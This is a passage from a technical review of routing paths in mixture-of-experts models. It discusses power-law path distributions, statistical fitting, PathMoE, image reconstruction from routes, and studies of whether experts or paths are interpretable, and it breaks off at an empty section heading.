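A shared hidden variable is the best of these explanations for the random networks. It applies equally to text and images, requires no training, and predicts an exponent of −1 without adjustment. But the mathematics assumes many observed variables, whereas a path in the top-1 networks has only 11 or 22 routed steps, and nobody has identified the hidden variable in a DNA. One could look for it by sorting the tokens by a candidate property, such as word identity or the contrast of a patch, and checking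 whether the tail shrinks within each group, as Aitchison and colleagues did with parts of speech.

The mechanism also doesn't predict the trained language network's exponent of −1.2. Other processes can generate power laws, and *Quantifying Relevance in Learning and Inference* (2022) lists several, including the Yule–Simon process, in which whatever is already common grows fastest. This process can't explain the random networks, because they had no training during which anything could grow. But it resembles the feedback that Shazeer and colleagues saw in MoE training, where experts that are chosen more often get more training and so are chosen even more often. The DNAs had no load balancing to counteract such feedback, so it may have steepened their distribution. Measuring the exponent at intervals during training would test this.

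### Whether a heavy tail is a good sign

The physicists Cubero, Jo and colleagues argue in *Statistical Criticality arises in Most Informative Representations* (2018) that a power law can serve as a "certificate of the efficiency" of a set of labels. If so, the distribution of paths would be evidence that paths are a good way to classify tokens.

Their argument uses two entropies. The resolution of a sample is the entropy of its labels, which here is the average number of bits needed to specify a token's path. The relevance is the entropy of the frequencies, which is the average number of bits needed to specify how common the token's path is. They reason that, without prior knowledge, only frequency distinguishes one label in a sample from another. If two paths each occur five times, swapping their names changes nothing. Relevance is therefore an upper limit on the useful information, and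 the rest of the resolution is noise.

If four of eight tokens take path a, two take path b, one takes path c and one takes path d, the resolution is 1.75 bits. The relevance is only 1.5 bits, because c and d count as a single category, "paths seen once". The 0.25-bit difference comes from distinguishing c from d. If every token had its own path, the resolution would reach its maximum of 3 bits and the relevance would be zero. If all eight shared a path, both would be zero.

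Between these extremes, Cubero and colleagues find that the samples with the highest relevance at a given resolution follow power laws. The number of labels seen k times is proportional to k^(−μ−1), which corresponds to a rank exponent of −1/μ. Giving up one bit of resolution gains μ bits of relevance. At μ = 1, which is Zipf's law, the gain equals the loss, so Cubero and colleagues regard this as the optimum. Below 1, further compression loses more than it gains. *On sampling and modeling complex systems* (2013) had already presented Zipf's law as the result of describing a system by its most informative variables.

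By this standard, untrained DNAs do better than the trained language network. Their exponent of −1 corresponds to μ = 1, the supposed optimum, while the trained network's −1.2 corresponds to about 0.83, on the lossy side. Random paths may be an efficient summary of the input, since random routers keep similar tokens together, but in that case meeting the standard has nothing to do with learning.

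Cubero and colleagues also say that their measure doesn't depend on what the labels refer to. If each token were given a path at random, with odds that followed Zipf's law, the paths would have the same distribution and get the same score, even though they would contain no information about the tokens. Their proof that the most informative labels follow power laws doesn't rule out other causes of power laws. *Quantifying Relevance in Learning and Inference* acknowledges that the reason power laws are so widespread "has so far remained elusive".

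### How much a straight line proves

These arguments depend on the path distribution being a power law. The usual evidence is a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes, but Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) show in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that this evidence is weak. They drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal distribution and an exponential distribution, and all three samples looked roughly straight.

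Estimating the exponent by fitting a line is also unreliable. They generated 10,000 values from a power law with a known exponent of 2.5 and fitted lines to them in several ways. Lines through histograms gave estimates between 1.2 and 1.5. Lines through rank-frequency plots did much better, but for whole-number data, such as counts of tokens on paths, the estimate was still 2.57 with a stated uncertainty of only 0.006. (These exponents describe how many items have a given frequency. On the same scale, the rank exponents of −1 and −1.2 correspond to 2 and about 1.83.)

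Clauset and colleagues recommend a longer procedure. They first estimate where the power law begins and which exponent makes the data most probable. They then generate many artificial samples from the fitted power law and measure how far each deviates from it. They reject the power law if no more than 10% of the samples deviate as far as the real data. Finally, they compare how well alternatives such as the lognormal fit the same data.

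Cowsik and colleagues don't say how they fitted their exponents or over what range of ranks, and they report no uncertainty or comparison with a lognormal. The bias that Clauset and colleagues found in rank-frequency fits is too small to explain the gap between −1 and −1.2, but fitting over a different range of ranks might explain it. Rank-frequency plots often bend at the top ranks, where a few paths dominate, and break into steps at the bottom, where many paths have only one or two tokens. The −1.2 also comes from a single network, so it doesn't show how much the exponent varies between networks trained from different initial weights.

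The most important omission is a comparison with a lognormal, because it would help explain why the traffic is concentrated. If the routing choices are independent, their probabilities multiply and should give something close to a lognormal, while a shared hidden variable should give a power law. The exact form matters less for measuring how much traffic the top paths carry, since a broad lognormal also puts many tokens on few paths.

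### Balanced experts with unbalanced paths

Most MoE models use load balancing, but both the balancing loss and the bias method work on each layer separately. Neither accounts for how choices in different layers combine, so a few paths can still carry many of the tokens.

In the example with individual odds, the tokens' probabilities of choosing A average one half, so A and B each receive exactly half of the tokens at every step. The balancing loss is therefore as low as it would be with perfectly even use. Yet the two most common paths, all A and all B, together carry 18% of the tokens, compared with 0.2% if all 1,024 paths were equally common.

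Balancing removes the other cause, unequal popularity among modules. If the modules were equally popular and the choices at each layer were independent, every path would be equally common. In a well-balanced MoE model, any heavy tail in the path frequencies must therefore come from dependence between the layers.

### An MoE model with shared routers

Gu and colleagues, at Apple, tried to strengthen this dependence. They argue that separate routers in every layer spread the tokens over so many paths that each path gets too little training. In their design, PathMoE, several consecutive layers share one router matrix, but each layer still has its own experts. With blocks of four layers, a 24-layer model has six routers instead of 24. Because the hidden state changes gradually, the shared matrix tends to pick the same expert number throughout a block, but it can pick a different one if the hidden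 state changes enough.

PathMoE with blocks of four reached a perplexity of 12.29, against 12.91 for a standard MoE model of the same size. Its average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 49.62%, against 47.53% for the standard model. The standard model has 0.9 billion parameters, of which 0.37 billion are active, and each token uses four of the 16 experts in each layer.

Part of this advantage comes from load balancing, because the standard model had a balancing loss and PathMoE did not. Gu and colleagues also trained the two missing combinations:

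| Average accuracy | With balancing loss | Without balancing loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate routers | 47.53% | 47.98% |
| Routers shared by four layers | 48.14% | 49.62% |

Shared routers therefore add 0.6 points with the loss and 1.6 points without it, not the full 2.1. The paper reports a standard deviation of about 0.28 points for a related comparison, so the 0.6-point gain could be partly noise. The paper doesn't break down the perplexities in this way. The better evidence comes from two 16-billion-parameter models trained without the loss. PathMoE averaged 50.34%, against 48.39% for the other model, and did better on ten of twelve benchmarks.

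Whether PathMoE does better because it uses fewer paths is less clear. When all 24 layers shared one router, perplexity was 12.92, no better than with separate routers. Another variant reused each routing decision for eight layers, which leaves only 16³ = 4,096 possible paths. Its perplexity was 13.34, worse than the standard model's. Some coordination between layers seems to help, but forcing tokens onto ever fewer paths does not.

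Gu and colleagues sorted tokens into categories using word lists and spelling patterns, and displayed the most frequent tokens on selected paths. Besides the speech verbs, they found paths dominated by punctuation, people's names, expressions of time, or function words such as "the" and "of". Models with separate routers also had such paths, but the categories were more concentrated in PathMoE.

#### How concentrated the paths really are

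Gu and colleagues conclude that in both models, tokens cluster into a small fraction of the possible paths. This is true but hard to avoid, because they recorded the paths of only 7.18 million tokens, far fewer than there are possible paths. The counts in their appendix are more informative:

| | Separate routers | Routers shared by four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct paths | 6,263,708 | 5,109,282 |
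| Tokens per path, on average | 1.15 | 1.41 |
| Tokens alone on their path | at least 74% | at least 42% |
| Share of tokens on the top 100 paths | at most 13% | at most 29% |
| Routing entropy | 22.20 bits | 21.14 bits |

The limits in the third and fourth rows follow from the counts. With separate routers, for example, each of the 6.26 million paths carries at least one token, which leaves about 0.92 million tokens. Even if all of those took the top 100 paths, those paths would carry no more than 13% of the total. A few paths may still be far more common than the rest, but most tokens in the standard model take a path that no other token in the sample takes, so the paths with recognisable themes can't be typical of how the model routes tokens.

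The sample size limits how high the estimated entropies can be. Routing entropy is −Σ P log₂ P over all paths, and Gu and colleagues estimate each P as the share of sampled tokens that take that path. If each of the 7.18 million tokens took its own path, the estimate would be log₂ of 7.18 million, or 22.78 bits, however many paths the model would use on more text. The standard model's 22.20 bits is close to that maximum, so it mostly reflects the size of the sample.

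How far the true entropies might exceed the ceiling depends on how strongly the layers are linked. After matching up the expert numbers of neighbouring layers, Gu and colleagues found that a token's top expert stays the same from one layer to the next 62% of the time with separate routers and 85.6% of the time with shared ones. These rates alone would allow entropies of up to about 60 and 31 bits respectively. So PathMoE probably concentrates the tokens more, but the true difference may be far from the one bit they measured, which they describe as halving the effective number of paths. Measuring paths over fewer layers would give more reliable figures. Four layers have only 65,536 possible paths, so the same sample would supply an average of about 110 tokens per path.

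The 62% agreement rate also seems inconsistent with their theoretical argument, which assumes that separate routers in neighbouring layers choose almost independently. With 16 equally used experts, independent choices would agree only about 6% of the time. So even a standard MoE model has the kind of dependence between layers that can produce a heavy tail.

The PathMoE paper also reports 11% lower routing entropy, but this measures how evenly a single token's visits are spread over the expert numbers as it passes through the layers, not how tokens are spread over paths. A token that went to expert 3 in every layer would score zero, even if no other token took that path.

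#### What happens with fewer paths

In another test, Gu and colleagues randomly reassigned the expert numbers in each layer of the trained models, so that tokens went to the wrong experts. Scrambling every layer raised perplexity by about 5,300% with separate routers and by 237% with shared ones. They describe PathMoE as both more specialised and more robust. The smaller increase could also mean that its experts are more interchangeable, in which case it would matter less to the output which path a token takes.

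They tested the importance of the less common paths most directly by removing them. They trained PathMoE for 5,000 steps, 1.25% of the full run, identified the most common paths at that point, and then continued training with routing restricted to the top 10, 100 or 500. Average accuracy was 46.22% with 10 paths, 48.18% with 100, 48.86% with 500 and 48.71% without a restriction. The difference between the last two is well within the noise. Some effects on individual benchmarks were large. On HellaSwag, the model with 10 paths scored 39.34%, against 47.76% for the unrestricted model, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it scored three points higher than the unrestricted model.

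The unrestricted model in this test is also weaker than the best PathMoE model, which averaged 49.62%, so the restriction may hurt performance more than the comparison suggests. There are no perplexities for the restricted models, which would be more likely to reveal worse performance on rare kinds of text.

The unrestricted PathMoE with blocks of four spread 7.18 million tokens over 5.1 million paths. This is evidence against Gu and colleagues' interpretation of the result, that the model naturally concentrates on a moderate number of specialised paths. The restricted models had almost 99% of their training to adapt their experts to the remaining paths, so their scores are evidence that a model can learn to do without the rarely used paths, at least on these benchmarks, but not that an unrestricted model makes no use of them.

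## What do tokens on the same path have in common?

To see what kind of tokens take the same path, Cowsik and colleagues ran their top-1 image network on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which they had kept out of training. They recorded the path of each of the 9.8 million patches, then picked four paths and displayed 60 random patches from each.

The patches on the two common paths, at ranks 5 and 15, come from many kinds of photographs. Those at rank 5 contain edges, and those at rank 15 are areas of flat colour. The patches on the two rarer paths are more specific, showing parts of brass instruments at rank 775 and puzzle pieces at rank 941. Cowsik and colleagues call the features shared on common paths "high-level" and those on rare paths "low-level". Computer vision usually uses the terms the other way round, calling edges low-level and trumpets high-level, so "general" and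 "specific" are probably clearer.

A specific theme may come from very few photographs. The validation set has only 50 photographs of jigsaw puzzles, with 9,800 patches in total. If path frequencies followed Zipf's law exactly over a million paths, the path at rank 941 would have about 700 patches, fewer than there are in four photographs. If all of them showed puzzle pieces, the path would have a clear theme, but they would make up only about 7% of the patches in the jigsaw photographs, and we couldn't tell from the theme where most puzzle patches go.

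### Objects, backgrounds and outlines

In photographs with one clear object, some paths carry mostly patches of the object and others mostly patches of the background. Another group of patches lies along the boundary between the two. The paths therefore roughly divide the photograph into its parts, a task known as segmentation. Cowsik and colleagues connect the boundary patches with an earlier finding that, in MoE models for images, the patches that mattered most for classification were also boundary patches.

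The illustrations may make the division look a little tidier than it is. Their colours show how common each patch's path is, so two regions of the same colour could be on different paths that are equally common. Patches of sky also resemble each other more than they resemble a bird, so a network could separate sky from bird without representing objects. One could test for this by checking whether grouping patches by path matches hand-drawn object outlines better than simply grouping them by colour and texture does.

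### Rebuilding a photograph from its routes

Cowsik and colleagues also worked backwards, from the routes to a picture. They adapted activation maximisation, a technique that usually searches for an image that strongly activates one neuron. Their version works as follows:

1. They run a photograph through the network and record which module each patch goes to at each step.
2. They run an image of random noise through the same network and read off the probabilities that the routers give to the recorded modules.
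3. They adjust the pixels in the direction that raises these probabilities, and repeat this 2,048 times.

The quantity they maximise is

O(S) = Σₛ Σₜ ρ(s, t)

where s runs over the steps up to step S, t runs over the patches, and ρ(s, t) is the probability of the module that patch t of the original photograph took at step s. For top-2 routing, the sum includes both modules. With 196 patches, 11 steps and top-1 routing, it has 2,156 terms. It would be about 120 if the routers gave all 18 modules equal probability, and it can't exceed 2,156.

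Cowsik and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to explain what this should produce. If ρ is the probability of routing choice i given an image x, then

gradient of ρ = ρ × gradient of (log P(x | i) − log P(x))

Here P(x | i) is how common the image is among those that lead to choice i, and P(x) is how common it is overall. Each adjustment therefore makes the image more typical of that choice than of images in general. If feathers often lead to a choice, the procedure should add feathers, but it shouldn't add sky if sky is just as common in images that don't lead to that choice. The paper presents this as an intuition, because ρ may not be a true probability.

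The recorded routes contain much less information than the photograph, so one could expect at most a crude picture from them. Storing 2,156 choices among 18 modules takes at most about 9,000 bits, or 1.1 kilobytes, while the raw pixels take up about 150 kilobytes. The true figure for the routes is lower, since nearly all patches take the same modules in the early steps.

#### What comes back at each step

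Cowsik and colleagues repeated the procedure, each time including more of the steps, which they numbered from 0 to 10. Choices from steps 1 to 3 mainly bring back edges and texture, and those from steps 4 to 6 bring back areas of light and dark. The object suddenly becomes recognisable when they include step 7. The remaining steps refine details, such as how the parts of an animal fit together.

They interpret the jump between steps 6 and 7 as the point where the network starts to combine earlier information and classify the image. There is a simpler explanation for the top-1 network. Its routes hardly depend on the image before the sixth router, so its early choices contain almost nothing to reconstruct, and its early reconstructions do lack interesting features. But the top-2 network shows the same jump even though its early reconstructions have low-level features, so the simpler explanation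 is probably incomplete.

The main examples are three photographs, and the table shows how the network classified the final reconstructions.

| Original photograph | Top guess for the reconstruction | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bell pepper | Spotlight | 48% |
| Hummingbird | Hummingbird | 55% |
| Welsh springer spaniel | Papillon (another breed of dog) | 44% |

The network's top five guesses were all birds for the hummingbird and all dog breeds for the spaniel. Cowsik and colleagues say the reconstructed pepper image shows three peppers, but the network's top guess was spotlight, followed by matchstick, candle, car mirror and snowmobile. Several of these are bright objects often photographed against a dark background, so the reconstruction may have preserved the pattern of light better than the features that identify a pepper.

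How much this failure matters depends on how well the optimisation worked. Cowsik and colleagues don't report how many of the original routing choices the finished images reproduce. If the pepper image reproduces nearly all of them, two images can take almost the same routes and still get different labels, so the routes leave out something the classification depends on. If it reproduces only some of them, we can conclude less about routes from the result.

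#### Lost colours

In the reconstructions, the peppers are pink instead of yellow, and the dog is white instead of black. Cowsik and colleagues take this as evidence that routing follows "specifically semantic boundaries", meaning that it depends on what things are, not their colour.

However, the procedure itself may have removed the colour. It randomly transforms the image at every adjustment to stop the optimisation from producing meaningless high-frequency patterns. One of these transformations multiplies each colour channel by a random factor and adds a random amount. The factor is eˢ, where s has a standard deviation of 1, so it often more than doubles a channel or cuts it by more than half. This would make colour hard to recover even if the routes depended on it. Repeating the experiment without this transformation would show which explanation is right.

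Other parts of the procedure make the results look more like photographs by favouring smooth images with natural combinations of colours, but they can't explain why a bird appears when the routes come from a photograph of a bird. However, Cowsik and colleagues show no reconstructions from an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the result depends on what the routers learned. Routes in an untrained network also depend on the image and might be enough to recover its rough layout.

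### Reconstructing from one group of patches

In another version of the experiment, Cowsik and colleagues fixed the routes of only one group of patches, where a group is all the patches in a photograph that take the same path through the whole network. One such group lies along the outline of a hummingbird. The objective is the same sum as before, but t runs only over the patches in the chosen group.

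They still optimise the whole image, including the pixels outside the group. Those pixels can affect the group's routes because attention moves information between patches, especially in the early steps, when most patches go to the same modules. So whatever appears outside the group should be something the group's routes depend on.

Starting from noise, the procedure recovered only general features, such as the whiteness of a dog, the texture of cloth or the cloudiness of a sky. Keeping the group's original pixels and optimising only the rest gave much more detailed results. The procedure then recovered the inside of the hummingbird from its outline, and extended a shirt's colour from one part to the rest.

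Cowsik and colleagues report recovering only the object the group belongs to. For example, they recover the shirt without the dog below it, and the sky without the hummingbird in front of it. They suggest that routing decisions are largely about segmenting objects. Boundary patches are a partial exception, because they also yield some of the background.

The hummingbird is better evidence for this than the shirt. The procedure penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, so it would tend to spread the shirt's colour even if the routes contained no information about shirts. This smoothing alone is unlikely to produce the inside of a bird. A useful control would keep the original pixels but replace the group's recorded routes with those from an unrelated photograph.

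### Words on the same path

For language, Cowsik and colleagues followed two short passages through the top-1 network. One is the opening of Wikipedia's article on neural networks. The other, which they wrote themselves, is mostly the word "dinner" and question marks, with a few names of other meals and some misspellings.

They focus on R1, which is the second router because numbering starts at 0. The first router sends most tokens in both passages to a single module, while R1 divides them much more finely. One R1 module receives "neural", "network", "brain" and "neuron" from the Wikipedia passage, and "dinner", "lunch" and "breakfast" from the other. A second module receives punctuation, and a third receives the word pieces "syn" and "apses" from the Wikipedia passage and "d", "inn" and "ar" (from "dinnar") from the other. In the Wikipedia passage, plural nouns and verb forms also have their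 own modules.

The groups don't fit these labels neatly. Commas go to a different module from full stops, and the word pieces "sign" and "al" go to a module that mostly receives words such as "connected" and "artificial". Cowsik and colleagues describe another module as receiving prepositions, but its only tokens in the Wikipedia passage are "or" and "and", which are conjunctions. The module for neurons and meals groups related words within each passage, but it's hard to say what the two sets have in common, except perhaps that both relate to the main subject of their passage.

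They also collected tokens that share a complete path through all 22 routed steps:

| Rank of path | Typical tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 | is, are, was, were |
| 2 | full stops |
| 4 | of, for |
| 8 | using, against, on, includes, identify |
| 64 | Independence, Society, president, author, website |
| 1,024 | all |
| 4,096 | project, image, production, identity |
| 16,384 | strongly, negatively, closely, badly |
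| 32,768 | than |
| 65,536 | this |
| 131,072 | commas |
| 1,048,576 | a single full stop |

Some of these paths are easy to name. Others need a looser description, such as "human endeavors" for rank 64, and another person might well describe them differently. A language network with separate attention and MLP modules gave similar results. One of its paths carries forms of "to be" and another carries "your", "our" and "my". Full stops dominate its paths at ranks 0, 2 and 4,096.

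Cowsik and colleagues think the path of full stops at rank 2 may carry out "sentence-level attention". By the time a full stop reaches the later modules, its hidden state can contain information about the whole sentence. If full stops from different sentences go to the same module, they can exchange this information directly. This is plausible, but tokens on other paths can pass through the same modules. Only the attention weights would show whether the full stops attend mainly to each other.

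#### Common words on rare paths

Common words such as "all", "than" and "this" appear on rare paths, which Cowsik and colleagues attribute to context. For example, "this" could refer to a noun that follows it or to the whole previous sentence, and these uses might need different processing.

They present this as a hypothesis, and it can't be tested from their lists, which contain only the tokens without the surrounding text. The path at rank 65,536 has 19 tokens, all "this". These tokens could share a grammatical role, but they could also come from a phrase that many web pages copy or from similar positions in a document. A simple first check would be to read the sentences around them and compare those with sentences in which "this" takes other paths.

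### Untrained networks group patches too

Cowsik and colleagues repeated the image inspection on a DNA with random initial weights and were somewhat surprised to find that its paths also group patches. The patches in each of these groups look nearly identical, whereas patches on the same path through the trained network can look quite different but still share a theme.

#### Why similar patches stay together

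Research on signal propagation explains why an untrained network does this. It studies how the similarity between two inputs changes as they pass through random layers. In a wide network, as *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) sets out, the covariance C between the hidden states of two inputs changes from one layer to the next according to

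new C = σ_w² · E[φ(u₁) φ(u₂)] + σ_b²

Here σ_w² and σ_b² set the size of the random weights and biases, φ is the layer's nonlinear function, and E is the average over pairs of normally distributed numbers u₁ and u₂ that have the old variances and covariance. The formula has no term for what the inputs depict, so a random network groups them by surface similarity. For example, it may separate two photographs of a trumpet taken from different angles, because their pixels can be very different.

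Each layer multiplies the squared distance between two almost identical inputs by a factor χ, which determines whether they stay similar. DNAs start at the boundary between shrinking and amplifying such differences, which corresponds to χ = 1 in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016). At χ = 1, the squared distance stays about the same over 12 layers, whereas a χ of 0.5 would shrink it by a factor of about 4,000 and a χ of 2 would initially make it grow by the same factor.

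Transformers are more complicated because attention also mixes the tokens. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) describes rank collapse, in which the hidden states of all tokens become alike. Small initial weights and strong residual connections help prevent it. A DNA has both, since its weights start with a standard deviation of 0.02 and each module adds a change to the hidden state.

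The DNA's update rule also builds on *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians* (Doshi, He and Gromov, 2021), which showed that the right combination of residual connections and layer normalisation (rescaling each hidden state to a standard size) makes a network critical for any initial weights. Two nearly identical patches should therefore still have nearly identical hidden states when they reach each router, so the router will send both to the same module unless its two highest scores are almost tied.

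#### An uneven comparison

The trained and untrained networks differ in more than training. The trained network uses top-1 routing, so the patches in each group share a path, while the untrained one uses top-2 routing, so they share a ribbon. At each step, the untrained network's router picks two of 24 modules, which gives 276 possible pairs, while the trained network's router picks one of 18 modules. Ribbons therefore divide patches more finely, and we would expect patches on the same ribbon to look more alike even if training made no difference. Two of the untrained examples also come from much rarer routes, ranked 10,004 and 10,006.

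Cowsik and colleagues show no tokens from an untrained network for language. Such a network would probably also have paths that carry only "than", because every occurrence of the word starts from the same list of numbers. The trained network also has a path with "is", "are", "was" and "were". Before training, these words start from unrelated random numbers, so an untrained network would be unlikely to group them. Paths that carry different words are therefore better evidence of learning than paths that carry a single word, even though single-word paths look purer.

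### What a quantitative test would need

Cowsik and colleagues came up with all of these descriptions by looking at examples themselves. They chose the patches within each path at random, but they don't explain why they chose image paths 5, 15, 775 and 941. They had less room to pick clear examples for language, since all the ranks they show except 0 are powers of two, but they show only 11 of the 21 powers of two up to 1,048,576. They didn't use blind raters or score their descriptions, so we don't know what share of paths a person could name.

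A score alone wouldn't be enough. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found this for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Sparse autoencoders break a network's hidden states down into a few active features out of many possible ones. A language model wrote a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the right tokens were highlighted in other examples.

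They tested language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Features from models with random weights often scored about as well as those from trained models, especially at the larger sizes. Scores fell almost to chance when each occurrence of a word started from fresh random numbers. The random models' features therefore seem to have scored well because they responded to particular words, which are easy to describe.

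A similar test for paths could work like this:

1. Draw paths at random in proportion to their traffic, so that the results apply to typical tokens.
2. Have one rater describe each path from half of its tokens, shown with the surrounding text or picture.
3. Have another rater, who doesn't know which network the path comes from, use the description to pick out the other half from a mixture with tokens on other paths.
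4. Repeat this with an untrained network that has the same modules and the same type of routing, using groups of the same size.

For language, the mixture should include the same words on other paths. Otherwise a rater could score perfectly on the path at rank 32,768 just by looking for "than". If raters can tell the "than"s on this path from other "than"s, that would support the explanation from context.

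Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how many different words each feature responds to, and the same measure would work for paths. A path with only "than" has an entropy of zero, while one split evenly between "is", "are", "was" and "were" has an entropy of two bits. In Heap and colleagues' trained models, features became less tied to particular words in later layers, but this didn't happen in the random models. High entropy alone could mean that a path carries a random mixture of words, so the most interesting paths would have both high entropy and descriptions that raters can use successfully.

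## In mixture-of-experts models, does the path say more than the single expert?

A path includes the expert chosen in every layer, so it contains at least as much information about a token as any one of those experts does. It is less clear whether the path is also easier to interpret. Researchers first studied single experts, and three 2024 studies of open models reached different conclusions about what those experts respond to.

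### Three answers about single experts

In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) looked for experts that had specialised in subjects such as mathematics or biology. Their model, Mixtral 8x7B, has eight experts in each of its 32 layers, and each token uses two of them. The routers picked the experts in almost the same proportions for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. The proportions differed slightly only for a collection of synthetic mathematics problems. Jiang and colleagues did find some patterns related to the form of the text. For example, indentation in code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers. In a middle layer, about a quarter of tokens had the same top expert as the token before them, twice the rate expected by chance.

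Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMoE*, found that experts specialised little by subject either, but a great deal by token. The word piece "ed" went to the same few experts whether it ended "preferred" or "led". The tokens most often sent to one expert included "have", "has" and "had", and those most often sent to another included "can", "will" and "would". They concluded that routing depended mostly on the token's identity and little on its context. An early DeepSeek model showed the same pattern, but Mixtral did not. Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas (2024), in *Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context*, tested the *OpenMoE* conclusion on pairs of texts that people had rated for similarity. Context refined the routing in encoder layers, which read a whole text at once, but made much less difference in decoder layers, which generate text.

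In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) did find specialisation by subject. Their model, OLMoE-1B-7B, has 64 experts per layer and uses eight per token, so each expert would receive 12.5% of the tokens from any subject if routing were uniform. One expert in the first layer received nearly all the tokens from arXiv papers. Mixtral's experts stayed close to uniform routing on the same measure, so the disagreement with Jiang and colleagues comes from the models, not the method.

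Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Mixtral's developers made its experts from copies of a trained dense model's MLPs, which would have left the experts too similar to specialise much. Xue and colleagues give the same explanation for Mixtral's lack of token-level routing. The number of experts may also matter. The average Mixtral expert processes a quarter of all tokens, twice the share of an OLMoE expert, so it has less room to specialise in a narrow subject.

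Some OLMoE experts look easy to name. In one middle layer, the same expert was the top choice for 98% of the occurrences of "Jesus" and 81% of those of "pray". Another was the top choice for most occurrences of "brother", "daughter" and "husband". But these figures measure how often a word goes to an expert, and most of the words that expert processes could still be unrelated.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, looked at more of what each expert does and found that experts responded to a mixture of subjects. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when a router would select a given expert, and sorted all the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all its features in one cluster. On average, an expert's 20 features fell into 10.8 clusters in a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b,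 an open-weight model from OpenAI. One expert responded to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs".

Random features would fall into 16.6 clusters on average, so Lasy and colleagues infer that experts keep some coherence. But that baseline assumes clusters of equal size. If a few clusters were much larger than the rest, random features would fall into fewer clusters, and the experts would look less coherent by comparison.

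Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why experts would take on unrelated tasks. An expert can store two computations with little interference if the model rarely uses both at once, so preprocessor directives pair better with spices than with another kind of code. Load balancing may also have this effect, because when most of a small training batch is about one subject, spreading the tokens evenly sends that subject's tokens to many experts.

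They add that paths might be easier to interpret than experts. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst and colleagues (2026) prefer to analyse whole experts, after finding that neurons inside experts are less polysemantic than those in dense models.

### Predicting parts of speech from paths

Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, tested how much whole paths reveal about grammar. They ran 5,000 English sentences (about 116,000 tokens) through six MoE models. For each model, they trained a small classifier to predict a token's part of speech using only the experts that processed the token in each layer.

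| Model | Experts per layer | Accuracy with all active experts | Accuracy with top expert only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 16 | 89% | 88% |
| DBRX | 16 | 86% | 83% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 84% | 83% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 | 82% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 64 | 80% | 80% |
| OLMoE | 64 | 75% | 72% |

Always guessing a word's most common part of speech is 91% accurate, so the paths are less informative than the word itself. Antoine and colleagues still regard their classifier's accuracy as evidence that routers capture syntax, because the classifier isn't given the word.

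However, the classifier may be able to identify the word itself from its path. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained networks to reconstruct text from expert selections alone. A simple network recovered 63.1% of tokens, and a transformer that decoded sequences of 32 tokens recovered 91.2%. A classifier that can recognise "the" from its path can label it a determiner even if the routing does not reflect grammar. Antoine and colleagues also split their data by token, so common words appear in both the training and test sets, and pieces of a single word can be divided between them. Testing on words missing from the training set, or on words such as "drink" that can be a noun or a verb, would separate grammar from word identity.

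The ranking of the models may partly reflect the classifier. It receives a Mixtral path as 64 values, one for each of the two experts chosen in each of 32 layers, so the expert numbers seem to be treated as ordinary quantities. If so, the classifier starts out treating expert 7 as similar to expert 8, although the numbering is arbitrary. This should do more harm when there are more experts, and the three models with about 60 experts per layer do have the three lowest scores.

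The study doesn't directly compare paths with single experts. For single layers, Antoine and colleagues measured the share of each part of speech that went to its most frequent experts, counting as many experts as one token uses. The average was 39% to 52%, depending on the model, compared with 7% to 25% under uniform routing. This shows clear specialisation, but the shares can't be compared directly with the classifier's accuracy. They also removed layers from the paths and found that, in three models, removing the early layers lowered the classifier's accuracy more than removing the late ones. Training the classifier on one layer at a time would show how much the rest of the path adds.

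### What a router can and cannot read

The most ambitious case for paths is in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, by Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026). It starts from the router's formula, Wx. Each expert's score is the product of the token's hidden state x with one row of W, so any part of x at right angles to all the rows contributes nothing. This makes it possible to split the hidden state exactly into a part that the router can read and a part that it can't:

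x = x_vis + x_blind, where x_vis = Px and x_blind = (I − P)x

Here I is the identity matrix, and P projects x onto the row space of W, the set of all weighted sums of W's rows. To find P, Ye and colleagues take the singular value decomposition of the router matrix, W = UΣVᵀ, keep the columns of V with non-zero singular values, and compute P = VVᵀ from them. Then Wx_blind = 0, so the scores depend only on x_vis.

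Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Suppose a router has two experts, A with the row (1, 1) and B with the row (−1, −1). Both rows lie on the same diagonal line, so the router can read only a token's position along that line. A token with the hidden state (3, 1) splits into

(3, 1) = (2, 2) + (1, −1)

The visible part (2, 2) gives A a score of 2 + 2 = 4 and B a score of −4. The blind part (1, −1) adds zero to both scores. A second token at (1, 3) has the same visible part and the opposite blind part, so it gets the same scores and also goes to A. But A receives the whole hidden state, so it can still process the two tokens differently.

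In a real model, the visible part has at most as many dimensions as there are experts. The limit is 32 out of 2,880 dimensions in gpt-oss-20b and 128 out of 2,048 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the lowest and highest fractions among the six models that Ye and colleagues studied. Each router therefore uses at most 6.25% of the dimensions. Ye and colleagues call the visible part "control" and the blind part "content". Those names don't quite follow from the algebra, because the expert also processes the visible part, so that part can be content too.

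### How coarse choices combine

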